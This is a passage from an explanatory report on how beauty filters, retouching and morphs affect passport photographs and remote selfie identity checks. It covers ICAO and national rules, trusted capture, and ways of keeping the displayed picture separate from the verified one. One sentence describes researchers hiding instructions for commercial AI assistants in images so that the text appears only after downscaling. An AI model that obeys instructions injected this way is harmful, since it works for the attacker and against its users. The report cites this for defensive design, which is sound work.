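| 90%, as for VGG19 | About 54,500 | 72 | 6 |

If the detector reacts mildly to retouching, the office misses 12 of the morphs it would otherwise have caught. If it reacts as strongly as VGG19, the office misses nearly all of them. Differential detectors, the more likely choice for renewals, may respond much less to smoothing because they compare identities, but they could respond more strongly to reshaping. None of the NIST results above measures either effect.

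There is some evidence for each step of the argument except the last. The Cagliari study shows that smoothing can cause false alarms, though only in two old networks and on few pictures. NIST's guidance supports the next step. It advises low-risk offices to set thresholds by the number of alarms they can investigate, and describes an airport that makes its face matcher less strict to offset the false alarms from morph detection. These are illustrations of sensible policy, not observations of what agencies have done. Howard and colleagues made a similar argument about liveness checks in poor light, also without measuring how operators respond. No published study appears to show that a real agency relaxed its checks because of retouched photographs, or that a morph got through as a result.

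An office could also respond to the extra alarms by refusing the photograph and asking for an unretouched one, without deciding whether the first was a morph or merely retouched. An honest applicant would face the cost and delay of a new picture. An attacker would have to submit another morph and risk detection again, or give up. The argument is therefore strongest where asking again is difficult, as at a busy border gate, where the traveller can't replace the photograph already in the passport.

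## What do official rules say about edited photographs and remote capture?

A passport office can keep altered faces out of its records by forbidding edited photographs or by controlling the camera. Countries combine the two in different ways. Services that check identities online can't control the customer's phone, so standards bodies tell them to look for false data instead.

### The international rule for passport portraits

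The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the specifications that let one country read another's passports. The eighth edition (2021) of ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* requires the portrait to be a true likeness of the holder and forbids digitally altering or enhancing it "to change the subject's appearance in any way".

Read literally, this bans skin smoothing and face reshaping. It is less clear about a picture that someone has only brightened, because the face itself stays the same. ICAO's detailed instructions let passport offices crop a portrait but not stretch it, since stretching changes the face's proportions. A scanned portrait must keep the colours of the submitted one, and ICAO advises against using sharpening software to make up for a poor scanner.

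ICAO also wants the printed portrait to show wrinkles, moles and scars as small as two millimetres, which are among the first things a beauty filter removes. Ngan and Grother advise investigators who suspect a morph to check whether a mole or scar in one photograph is missing from another, so a studio that removes a mole as a courtesy could make an honest person's passport look suspicious. Ngan and Grother caution that a missing feature is not conclusive, since surgery or cosmetics could also explain it.

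The picture printed in a passport must come from the same digital source as the one in the chip, but ICAO accepts differences that arise in printing, including a removed background and "image enhancements". A border gate that reads the chip avoids these changes, but a bank's app that photographs the printed page does not.

ICAO's 2018 technical report on portrait quality does not cover the prevention of morphing and presentation attacks, so a photograph could meet the quality requirements and still combine two people's faces. ICAO's publications page, which includes documents from October 2026, still lists both the 2018 report and the eighth edition of the specifications.

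The ninth edition is due for final approval in June 2027, according to ICAO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Traveller Identification Programme (TAG/TRIP) Fifth Meeting Report* (2025). A new part on biometrics will bring together the rules for encoding faces, fingerprints and irises in the chip. Most of the changes are editorial or clarify existing text, so a stricter rule on photo editing seems unlikely.

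Countries are also changing the data format of the portrait in the chip. Border systems had to be able to read the new format, ISO/IEC 39794-5, by early 2026 (ICAO's report says February in its text and 1 January in a footnote). Countries must issue all new passports in this format by January 2030. In a test in October 2024, 25% of the sample passports had correctly encoded portraits, and in a second test four months later, 82% did. The new format doesn't show whether someone edited the picture before the office encoded it.

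Two other standards could affect which photographs offices accept. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* sets requirements for software that measures how closely a face picture follows the portrait rules. An office could use it to reject poor pictures automatically, but a high quality score doesn't prove that a picture is unedited. The second standard, ISO/IEC 25447, was still a draft in April 2025 and covers face pictures taken in less controlled conditions. Mahlmeister (2025), in *ISO/IEC 25447 Less constrained face capture*, expected publication at the end of 2026 and said the text would become part of ISO/IEC 39794-5 after ICAO adopts it. If that happens, countries may find it easier to accept pictures taken outside a studio or passport office.

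### Which edits national offices accept

ICAO addresses its rule to governments, and each government decides what to tell applicants. The British and Australian rules differ even on simple edits. The UK's public instructions also differ from its instructions to staff.

| Edit | UK, instructions to the public | UK, instructions to staff | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed brightness or contrast | Not allowed | Accept | Not allowed |
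| Shadows or marks removed from the background | Not allowed | Accept, if the person's image is unaffected | Not allowed |
| Blemishes removed | Not allowed | Reject | Not allowed |
| Facial features enlarged or reduced | Not allowed | Reject | Not allowed |
| Filter that makes the person look younger or older | Not allowed | Reject | Not allowed |

The public instructions are on the UK government's page *Get a passport photo*, which requires a digital photograph to be "unaltered by computer software". The staff column comes from HM Passport Office's *Photo standards (accessible)* (2026), its guidance for examiners who process applications. The Australian rule is in the Australian Passport Office's *#NoFilter* (2023), which bans all retouching, including the removal of moles, wrinkles, scars and backgrounds.

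The British public rule is easy to follow, and the staff rule avoids rejecting people for trivial edits. The staff rule also fits the research fairly well, since reshaping impairs recent face matchers far more than colour changes do. Its ban on removing blemishes goes further than that evidence supports, but examiners also have to judge whether a picture is a true likeness, and one with scars removed may not be.

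HM Passport Office's guidance does not mention artificial intelligence. An AI tool that enlarges the eyes would fall under the same ban as any other program. The ban is harder to apply to a tool that generates a new portrait from several selfies, because there is no original photograph to compare the portrait with. The examiner would have to rely on the requirement for a true likeness.

The US State Department explicitly tells passport applicants not to change their photographs with computer software, phone apps, filters or artificial intelligence. Applicants may still submit an altered picture without knowing it, because many phones process portraits before saving them.

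Similar rules apply to other documents. British visa applicants must supply a photograph that is unaltered "by computer software or through other means", according to *How to take a photo for a visa application or permission*. Latvia's seafarers' registry repeats ICAO's wording almost exactly in *Requirements for digital face image (an electronically delivered photograph)*.

### How the UK enforces its rule

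British applicants can take their own passport photograph with a phone while applying online, or enter a code that retrieves one from a booth or shop. The system uses software, staff and the applicant's declaration to enforce the rules, but the software doesn't appear to check for editing.

According to HM Passport Office, the automatic photo checks include picture size, distance from the camera, eye position, head tilt, contrast, focus and brightness. A portrait edited to smooth the skin and slightly narrow the jaw could pass all of these. If a check fails, the applicant can take another picture or submit the same one with an explanation. Every applicant must confirm that the photograph meets the rules.

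When an applicant overrides a failed check, the system creates a task for an examiner, who decides whether to accept the picture. HM Passport Office tells examiners to check the photo standards only on applications that have such a task. On other applications, they don't need to ask for a new photograph unless the existing one could embarrass the office or cause trouble at a border. The guidance lists seven such problems, including an upside-down picture, a face mask, a mirror image and a photograph that is clearly of somebody else, but it does not list enhancement of the face.

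Suppose that 500 of 10,000 applicants have smoothed their skin in their photographs, and that the system creates a photo task for 10% of applications (an invented figure), whether or not the photograph is edited. Examiners would check about 50 of the smoothed photographs against the standards, and might miss the smoothing in some. For the other 450, HM Passport Office would rely on the applicants' declarations. It also uses facial matching and comparisons by examiners to confirm identity, which might expose a heavily reshaped face in a renewal, where there is an earlier photograph.

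An applicant's declaration can sometimes settle a case even after an examiner has noticed something odd in a photograph. Photographs flipped from left to right may cause problems at a border, and many phone cameras show selfies that way. An examiner who suspects a mirror image phones the applicant and must accept the picture if the applicant confirms that it is a true likeness.

ICAO requires a portrait taken within six months of the application and recommends refusing any older than three months. HM Passport Office is stricter and requires one taken within the last month. Requiring a recent photograph limits how much the applicant's face can have changed since it was taken, but doesn't limit how much software can have altered the image.

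### Countries that control the camera

Since May 2025, Germans applying for passports and identity cards have had two main ways to supply a photograph. They can have it taken at the office or by a certified photographer, who sends it to the office electronically. Applicants no longer bring the picture themselves, which removes the easiest way to submit a morph or a retouched portrait.

This arrangement relies on the photographer not to alter the face. A studio that smooths skin for its other customers could do the same to a passport photograph before sending it. Certification gives the authorities someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make editing impossible.

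Many German municipalities take photographs at their offices with PointID, a system from the state-owned printing company Bundesdruckerei. According to Biometric Update, Riccardo Konig of the interior ministry told a European Association for Biometrics event that the system isn't entirely uniform because its developers changed it to suit different municipalities. He called Germany's decentralised government the greatest challenge for taking photographs at offices, since laws and practices differ from place to place. The federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, certifies the capture devices.

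Sweden goes further by having police staff photograph applicants at the passport office, and applicants can't supply their own pictures. This makes a rule on filters hardly necessary, because the authority controls the camera and its processing. The authority must still check its equipment, since a camera with automatic skin smoothing would alter every applicant's picture in the same way.

### What trusted capture requires and costs

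Ngan and Grother distinguish two levels of trusted capture, which means taking the photograph in a way that stops the applicant from altering it. They do not rank the methods within the lower level. Certified photographers appear at both levels, presumably because trust depends on who supervises them and how they send the picture.

| Method | Level of trust | What makes it trustworthy | Main costs |
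|---|---|---|---|
| Staff photograph the applicant in person | Higher | A trusted attendant is present | Travel, staff time and equipment |
| Certified photographer at a town hall or post office | Higher | Staff have training and vetting, and send pictures directly and securely | Shorter journeys, but more sites to train and inspect |
| Certified photographer without such supervision | Lower | Certification | A studio visit, and checks on the photographer |
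| Photo booth | Lower | It sends protected pictures directly, blocks uploads and detects presentation attacks | Secure booths, and access for people who live far from one |
| Secure phone or tablet app | Lower | It resists injection and presentation attacks | Repeated security testing, and a suitable device |

Ngan and Grother mention travel, expense and inconvenience but give no prices. The other costs in the table follow from their conditions. German offices charge applicants six euros for a photograph, excluding the cost of an extra journey.

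A photo booth can encrypt a picture and send it straight to the passport agency, but without a liveness check, it would also send a morph that an applicant held up on a tablet. A phone app has the same problem and also runs on a device the applicant controls. An app that takes the picture itself is still much better than a web page that accepts any file, because the applicant would need a successful attack to submit an edited photograph.

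Whether in-person capture is worthwhile depends on how many people would otherwise apply from home. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million renewal applications containing 100 morphs, visiting an office takes each applicant 45 minutes.

| Policy | People who must visit | Hours spent | Morphs stopped | Hours per morph stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone visits an office | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 100 | 7,500 |
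| Only applicants flagged by the differential detector visit | About 10,070 | About 7,550 | 72 | About 105 |

Asking only flagged applicants to visit an office stops most of the morphs with about 1% of the travel. Stopping the other 28 takes about 26,500 hours of travel each. These figures assume that in-person capture stops every morph, and they leave out the staff who review flagged photographs and run the offices. The comparison also favours the detector, because it leaves out first-time applicants and counts only morphs, not retouched portraits.

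Requiring photographs to be taken in an office is less of a burden where applicants must attend anyway. Germany stores fingerprints in its passports, so applicants already visit an office, and taking a photograph there adds only a few minutes. The UK does not take fingerprints for passports and lets people apply from home, so an office photograph would mean a new trip for most applicants. This would be hardest on people who are ill, work long hours or live in remote areas. Ngan and Grother suggest taking photographs at town halls and post offices, partly to shorten such journeys.

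### What standards require of remote identity checks

When the bank in the earlier examples checks a customer's identity, the customer holds the camera. The bank could use a secure app, the least intrusive of the methods above, but it can't have an attendant with her at home.

SP 800-63A-4, published in July 2025, is the part of NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines that covers identity checks. Organisations outside the US federal government can also choose to follow it. It tells services to look for modified media and injected video. At the highest of its three assurance levels, a trained member of staff must meet the applicant in person, much as in a Swedish passport office, instead of relying on remote capture.

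The European standards institute ETSI has a comparable specification, TS 119 461, covering identity checks for trust services, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. The 2025 version calls for defences against injected as well as presented fakes, and CEN/TS 18099 provides a way to test defences against injection.

Under these requirements, a remote service has to decide whether the picture came from a real camera and whether anyone has tampered with it, whereas a passport examiner has to decide whether the photograph is a true likeness. A bank's tampering check could therefore flag a brightened portrait that a British examiner must accept, but it may not flag reshaping by the phone's own camera software.

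Enforcement also differs. NIST and ETSI expect the service to use technical controls, whereas the UK relies heavily on applicants to declare that their photographs are unedited. Both approaches apply when a bank compares a selfie with a passport photograph the customer took at home. The bank's detectors can examine only the selfie, and the passport's digital signature is valid even if the photograph was edited. If the same phone smoothed and reshaped the face in both images, they may match very well, and the bank would have no sign that neither shows the customer's face quite accurately.

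## How can the picture shown to the user be kept separate from the picture that is verified?

Customers who prefer a smoothed picture of themselves can still have one, because a bank can show them one version of their face and give its software another. The display copy is the version people see, and the verification copy is the version that goes to the matcher and the detectors.

Five design principles help keep the picture shown to the user separate from the one that is verified. Researchers have measured parts of the first two, but the other three rest mostly on reasoning about how the systems work.

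| Principle | What it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Split the data early | A filter meant for the screen reaches the matcher | Partly measured, for voices and in separate tests of matchers |
| Check the picture the matcher will receive | The bank checks one picture and relies on another | Measured on other image software, but not on identity checks |
| Protect the capture with hardware | Someone replaces the picture on its way to the bank | Reasoning, and one well-documented failure |
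| See and switch off effects | Honest customers send filtered video by accident | Reasoning |
| Record every change | Nobody can explain a wrong decision afterwards | Reasoning |

### Split the data early

The verification copy should branch off at the first point where the bank can rely on the data. In a phone app, this is usually where the app receives frames from the camera. The app can then smooth or brighten the preview without affecting the matcher. Data should never flow from the preview back into the verification copy. A developer who saved the selfie from the screen because it was easiest to reach would put the filter back into the check.

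The clearest published example of this separation concerns voices. Gautam advises matching the raw audio and keeping the cleaned version for transcription, and measurements support this advice. The evidence for faces is less direct. The filter studies suggest how a bank could benefit from keeping filters away from the matcher, but no published test appears to compare a complete identity check with and without the separation.

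An early split could also help expose injected video. In *Towards Secure Authentication*, Husseini and Dugelay propose taking uncompressed frames directly from the customer's device. Video that an attacker has found online has almost always been compressed, which leaves traces. These traces would be present even in a genuine recording of the victim, which has no manipulation for a deepfake detector to find.

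The researchers developed a neural network on 104 clips from five public collections for video-quality research, and tested it on a sixth collection of 30 clips. Its AUC for telling compressed frames from uncompressed ones was between 0.965 and 0.993, depending on the type of compression. For the lightest compression they tried, which hardly changes the picture, the AUC was 0.498, no better than guessing.

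They give no false-alarm rate, but if the test contained equal numbers of compressed and uncompressed frames, as the training did, their other figures imply that the network wrongly flagged about 15% of the uncompressed ones. At that rate, a bank that judged each customer on a single frame would turn away about 1,500 of 10,000 honest people. Using several frames might reduce this, although mistakes on frames from the same video are probably related. The clips were general footage, so the results may be different for selfies.

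The bank can separate the displayed picture from the verified one only after its program receives the video. If Windows has already changed the direction of the customer's gaze in the video, both copies contain the altered eyes. Both copies also contain any changes made by a filter program that supplies its video through a virtual camera.

### Check the picture the matcher will receive

If the liveness check examines a selfie at full size and the server then shrinks it for the matcher, the bank has checked one picture and relied on another. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, describes a similar mistake in the order of steps, in which programs validate their input before converting it to a standard form. In its example, a program confirms that a file's location starts with the name of a permitted folder, then converts the location to its standard form, which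 may point outside that folder. The remedy is to convert the input before checking it, and to make sure that the program doesn't decode the same input twice.

For faces, the conversion discards most of the picture. In matching experiments for a doctoral thesis, Husseini resized every face to 112 by 112 pixels. Shrinking a face that filled 600 by 600 pixels of a selfie to that size would leave about one pixel for every 29 in the original.

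Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone can prepare an image that looks like one thing at full size and another after software shrinks it. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced the problem to resizing methods that ignore many of the original pixels. In 2025, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits used the same weakness to attack commercial AI assistants with instructions that appeared only in the shrunken picture. These experiments on image classifiers and AI assistants show that a person and a program can end up with different pictures, but not how often this would defeat a face check.

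A bank can reduce the risk by deriving every image it uses from one upload. The server decodes the file once and runs its detectors on the decoded frames. It then shrinks one of those frames for the matcher, with a method that uses every pixel. ICAO's rule that both passport portraits come from a single digital source is similar. If an app sends a video for the liveness check and a separate still for the matcher, the bank also has to confirm that both came from the same capture.

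The rule is hard to follow exactly because the detectors and the matcher need different inputs. A face of 112 by 112 pixels has lost much of the fine detail that a liveness check may need, so checking only the shrunken picture would probably miss more attacks. The bank can examine both versions and confirm that they show the same face, but this takes more computing time.

### Protect the capture with hardware

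The first two principles assume that the frames came from the camera. Hardware such as infrared and depth sensors can provide evidence of this, since colour filters do not change their measurements.

With attestation, a protected part of the phone signs a statement that the genuine version of the bank's app is running on an unmodified system, and the bank verifies the signature before it trusts the frames. Apple's Face ID goes further and does the whole comparison in a protected area of the phone, as Husseini points out, whereas a remote check sends the picture to a server. Attestation doesn't verify what is in front of the camera, so an attacker could still hold a screen up to a phone that passes.

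Some camera makers sign pictures using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard lets a file carry a signed record of its origin and edits. In Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the camera signs each picture when it is taken. Sony also offers a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a screen. In December 2026 the service covered only still pictures, so it could not sign the short videos that many liveness checks use.

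Signing can fail even when nobody breaks the cryptography. Nikon (2025) added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 so that photographers could prove that a picture came from a Nikon camera. The company had foreseen some problems, so it restricted shooting while the function was on and added no provenance data to pictures edited in the camera.

On 4 September, Nikon confirmed a fault in the function. It suspended the service and published a notice the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The notice did not name the cause. A photographer, Adam Horshack, had found that the camera's multiple exposure mode, a creative feature that combines several shots into one, could lead it to sign a picture it had not taken. He later obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.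 heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that Horshack did not have to crack the camera's cryptography. The multiple exposure mode had let outside data into the picture before the camera signed it.

According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon's suspension of the service stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Nikon then invalidated every certificate it had issued and told customers that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". The common checking tools still accepted the pictures because, by default, they did not look up whether a certificate was still valid. With that check switched on, Horshack's pictures failed, as they should. Horshack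 thought that Nikon had done everything it could and asked the developers of one tool to change the default. Almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, the service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

The case involved a professional camera and no identity check, but a bank that relies on signed selfies would face the same two problems. It would have to check for withdrawn certificates every time and know what the phone can do to a picture between the sensor and the signature. If a beauty mode smooths the customer's skin before the phone signs the selfie, the smoothed picture will have a valid signature.

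Signing selfies on ordinary phones would also require hardware makers, operating system developers, software providers and liveness companies to work together. Husseini and Dugelay call signing at the hardware level the ideal solution to injection, but say these groups have not yet coordinated as it requires.

### See and switch off effects

Most people who send filtered video to a bank have probably forgotten that an effect is on. The bank's program can deal with this if the device reports which effects are active. Installed programs already get some of this information from Windows and Apple devices. For checks that run in a web page, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is working on standards for what browsers should pass on.

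W3C's *mediacapture extensions*, a set of proposed additions still labelled unofficial, would let a web page find out whether the camera is automatically framing the face, correcting the direction of the eyes or adding effects in response to gestures. If the device allows it, the page could ask for these to be turned off. A similar control covers voice isolation, which removes everything except the main speaker's voice and must be off by default under the draft. The browser would notify the page when the user changes a setting outside it, for example by switching on background blur in the operating system.

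According to Chrome for Developers' *Blur camera background*, a page in Google's browser can already check whether the operating system is blurring the background, and it is notified when that changes. But a developer who tested Safari 18.2 reported on WebKit Bugzilla, the public bug tracker for Apple's browser engine, that Safari gave the correct blur setting when the camera started and then never updated it. A page that relied on that first reading would miss blur that the customer turned on later.

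Requesting a setting isn't enough either, and the bank's page has to keep checking the settings during the capture. Under W3C's *Media Capture and Streams*, the main specification, the browser keeps delivering video even if conditions change and the camera no longer meets the page's requirements. The specification's example is a camera that lowers its frame rate in poor light.

A proposal called *camera effects* would make this easier by attaching the state of an effect to each video frame, which the page could read but not change. The proposal mentions exam monitoring, where the program could detect background blur and ask the student to turn it off. Suppose a bank customer records five seconds of video at 30 frames a second and switches on an effect after two seconds. With every frame labelled, the bank could use the first 60 frames and ignore the other 90. Without the labels, it might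 have to ask the customer to start again.

The effects named in the W3C draft do not include skin smoothing or face reshaping, and reshaping harms face matchers most. The browser can also report only what it has information about, and W3C's draft allows browsers to let users choose any source, including a recorded file. For privacy, W3C also wants browsers to stop revealing camera names to web pages. This would remove one clue to virtual cameras, though Kurmankhojayev and colleagues had already found the names unreliable.

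Controls over effects help honest customers avoid rejection, but a bank shouldn't count them as a defence against fraud, because an attacker who controls the browser can make it report anything.

### Record every change

Some processing always remains, so the verification copy should come with a record of the phone model and software version, the effects that were on, and each conversion by the app or the server. If the bank begins to reject twice as many owners of one phone after its maker releases an update, it can use these records to find the affected sessions and test the cause. Without them, the bank would see only a rise in its rejection rate.

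News photography is ahead of banking in this respect. In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations a system that keeps provenance records, adds trusted timestamps and verifies a picture's history from the moment of capture (Canon, 2026). It supports two camera models. Before it stopped working, Nikon's function was meant to let compatible editing software add its own entries alongside the original data.

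The record should also include changes made by the bank's own software, which may alter the face more than a beauty filter does. Husseini developed a method that uses a three-dimensional model to rebuild one of the two faces with the head position, expression and lighting of the other, so that these differences interfere less with matching. With the matcher AdaFace, average accuracy on three public collections rose from 98.79% to 98.87%. With MagFace, Husseini's thesis reports a rise from 98.82% to 99.29%, but its three separate results average only 98.96%. If a bank used such a method without recording it, someone might later store the rebuilt face, which is partly synthetic, as a reference photograph.

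An app can record whether effects were active, but on a phone that an attacker controls, the entry "no effects active" may be false unless protected hardware verifies the app. Missing records are also hard to interpret. If a picture from Nikon's camera has no provenance data, it might have been edited, or the photographer might never have applied for a certificate.

### A selfie check with a smoothed preview

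The following design applies the five principles to the woman who opens a bank account from her phone. The bank keeps a flattering preview because it expects fewer people to give up halfway.

| Stage | Display copy | Verification copy |
|---|---|---|
| The camera starts | Does not exist yet | The app reads which effects are on and switches off those it can |
| She takes the selfie | The app smooths the frames and shows them on the screen | The app keeps the same frames unsmoothed |
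| Before sending | The app stops using it | The app shows her the unsmoothed frame, then signs the frames and sends them with the record of changes |
| On the bank's server | Never arrives | The server verifies the signature and the attestation, decodes the frames once, runs the detectors and gives the matcher a face from the same frames |
| Afterwards | The app deletes it | The bank stores the decision, the scores and the record, and keeps the picture only if it has a legal or practical reason |

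The app should base its instructions to the user on the verification copy. If the preview brightens the user's face, they may think the light is good when the frames sent to the bank are too dark. Howard and colleagues found that liveness checks rejected many more honest people in low light, so a brightened preview could cause the rejections that separating the two pictures is meant to prevent.

The bank should also store smoothed selfies it keeps for other purposes, such as profile pictures in the app, separately from the reference photographs. Otherwise a later program might compare new selfies with the smoothed ones.

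The invented matcher described earlier illustrates the benefit. It rejected 0.6% of genuine customers when neither picture was filtered and 6.7% when a fairly strong filter had altered the selfie. If 3,000 of 10,000 honest customers leave such a filter on, the bank rejects about 240 people when the preview and the check share one copy, and about 60 when the check uses a separate, unfiltered copy. The difference would be much smaller for a filter that changes only colours.

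### Every camera processes its pictures

One objection is that no copy is truly unprocessed, including the picture most people would call the original. Each point on a typical sensor records only one colour, so software has to fill in the other two. The software also brightens the corners, which the lens leaves darker, and makes the usual corrections to colour and noise.

The verification copy can still be processed, as long as the bank knows what the processing is and it doesn't change from day to day, so that tests of the matcher and the detectors still apply. Husseini argues for moving the boundary of what counts as real as close to the sensor as possible. Every device processes pictures in its own way, and current detectors have to accept all the results as real, which makes fakes harder to recognise. If "real" meant data straight from the sensor, detectors would have less variation to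 learn.

Husseini and Dugelay tested a version of this idea in *RAW Data*. They trained a deepfake detector on 720 genuine videos and on artificial fakes made by blending each face with an altered copy of itself. They first converted all the pictures to a raw format. The table compares this detector with the same type of neural network trained in a similar way on ordinary pictures.

| Test collection | AUC, ordinary pictures | AUC, simulated raw data |
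|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 0.932 | 0.942 |
| DeepFakeDetection | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| FaceForensics++, same collection as the training videos | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Raw data helped slightly on two collections and hurt on the hardest one. The differences are small enough that another round of training might change them.

The more serious limit is that no sensor produced this data. There are no large public collections of raw face videos, so the researchers used software, trained on pictures from a single phone model, to estimate what the sensor would have recorded. Such software can't recover detail that a phone has already thrown away. The experiment therefore tests a change of format and shows little about how well a detector would work on data that had never been through a phone's processing. The paper also reports no test with beauty filters. The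 researchers call for large collections taken directly from sensors.

### The customer controls the phone

Separating the displayed picture from the verified one protects honest customers from their own filters. Even a perfect design can't stop an attacker's phone from sending the bank a false picture, so protection against attackers has to come from the hardware, the liveness check and tests of resistance to injection.

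Some customers have phones or computers that don't support hardware protection. If the bank lets them in by another route, attackers will use that route too. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 honest customers need the alternative, and all 100 attackers choose it because the protected route stops them. Attackers then make up one in 16 people on the alternative route, compared with one in 101 overall.

This makes the detectors more useful there. With the balanced setting from the first invented example, which flags 4% of honest people and misses 4% of attackers, the bank would flag 60 honest customers and 96 attackers on the alternative route. It could use the lenient setting for the other 8,500 customers and flag only 34 of them. In total it would flag 94 honest people, compared with 400 if it used the balanced setting for everyone, and catch the same number of attackers. However, people with older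 phones, who are often poorer, would face the stricter check. The calculation also assumes that no attacker gets through the protected route, and the Nikon case is a reason to doubt that.

### Raw data is large and private

A 12-megapixel sensor that records 10 bits per pixel produces 15 megabytes of raw data for every frame. Five seconds of video at 30 frames a second would come to more than two gigabytes, which few people would want to upload to open a bank account. The bank doesn't need all of it, and ten frames at one megapixel each would take about 12.5 megabytes, roughly as much as a few ordinary phone photographs. A phone could also run some of the checks and send only the results, but the bank would then have to trust that those results were genuine.

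Privacy is a harder problem. An unprocessed picture may show a skin condition or the room behind the customer. People often blur their background because they don't want strangers to see their homes. *camera effects* covers apps that must never send an unblurred frame off the user's device. But the surroundings can help a liveness check, as NIST's tests with cropped pictures showed.

As a reasonable compromise, the bank's own app could remove most of the background after capture and note this in the record. The bank would lose some evidence, but it would know why the background was missing and could test its detectors on pictures cropped in the same way. It could also delete the frames once it had made its decision. Raw frames would be useful for training detectors, so a bank that wanted to keep them should ask customers for separate permission.

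### Being judged on a picture the customer didn't see

Some customers may feel tricked if the screen shows one version of their face and the bank checks another. If the bank rejects a woman because of a shadow across her face and the preview removed that shadow, she also can't correct the problem or easily challenge the decision.

The design above deals with this by showing her the unsmoothed frame before she sends it. Trail of Bits similarly recommended that AI systems that shrink pictures show users what the model will receive. Some people will dislike the picture and take it again, or give up. The bank could test how many do by showing the frame to only half of its customers at first. If many give up, it could drop the smoothing from the preview, which would leave only one picture to explain.

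### When the copies can't be separated

Sometimes the bank never gets an unfiltered version. The customer's computer may have only a virtual camera, or the phone network may clean up her voice before it reaches the bank. The reference photograph may also have been filtered, and no change to the selfie check can undo that.

For live checks, the easiest fallback is to move to a phone, for example with a code on the bank's web page that opens the check in its app. A customer being verified by voice could record the sentence in the app, which may be able to get the microphone's audio before noise removal is applied. If neither is possible, the bank can accept the filtered sample as weaker evidence and also ask for other evidence, such as a fingerprint, a code sent to a known address or a visit to a branch.

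For stored photographs, Ngan and Grother prefer trusted capture, with detection software where agencies can't arrange it. The same order makes sense for retouched portraits, because detection software can only estimate whether a picture was altered, while supervised capture ensures that it wasn't. A bank can't control how a country takes its passport photographs, but it could take its own unfiltered reference picture the first time a customer passes a strong check, for example in a branch, and compare later selfies with that one.

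If the bank cannot avoid filtered samples, it should at least test its system with common filters on and off. If a filter causes many rejections, the bank can tell customers to switch it off. If a filter causes the system to miss attacks, the bank can refuse samples that show signs of it or train its detectors on filtered examples of both genuine people and fakes.
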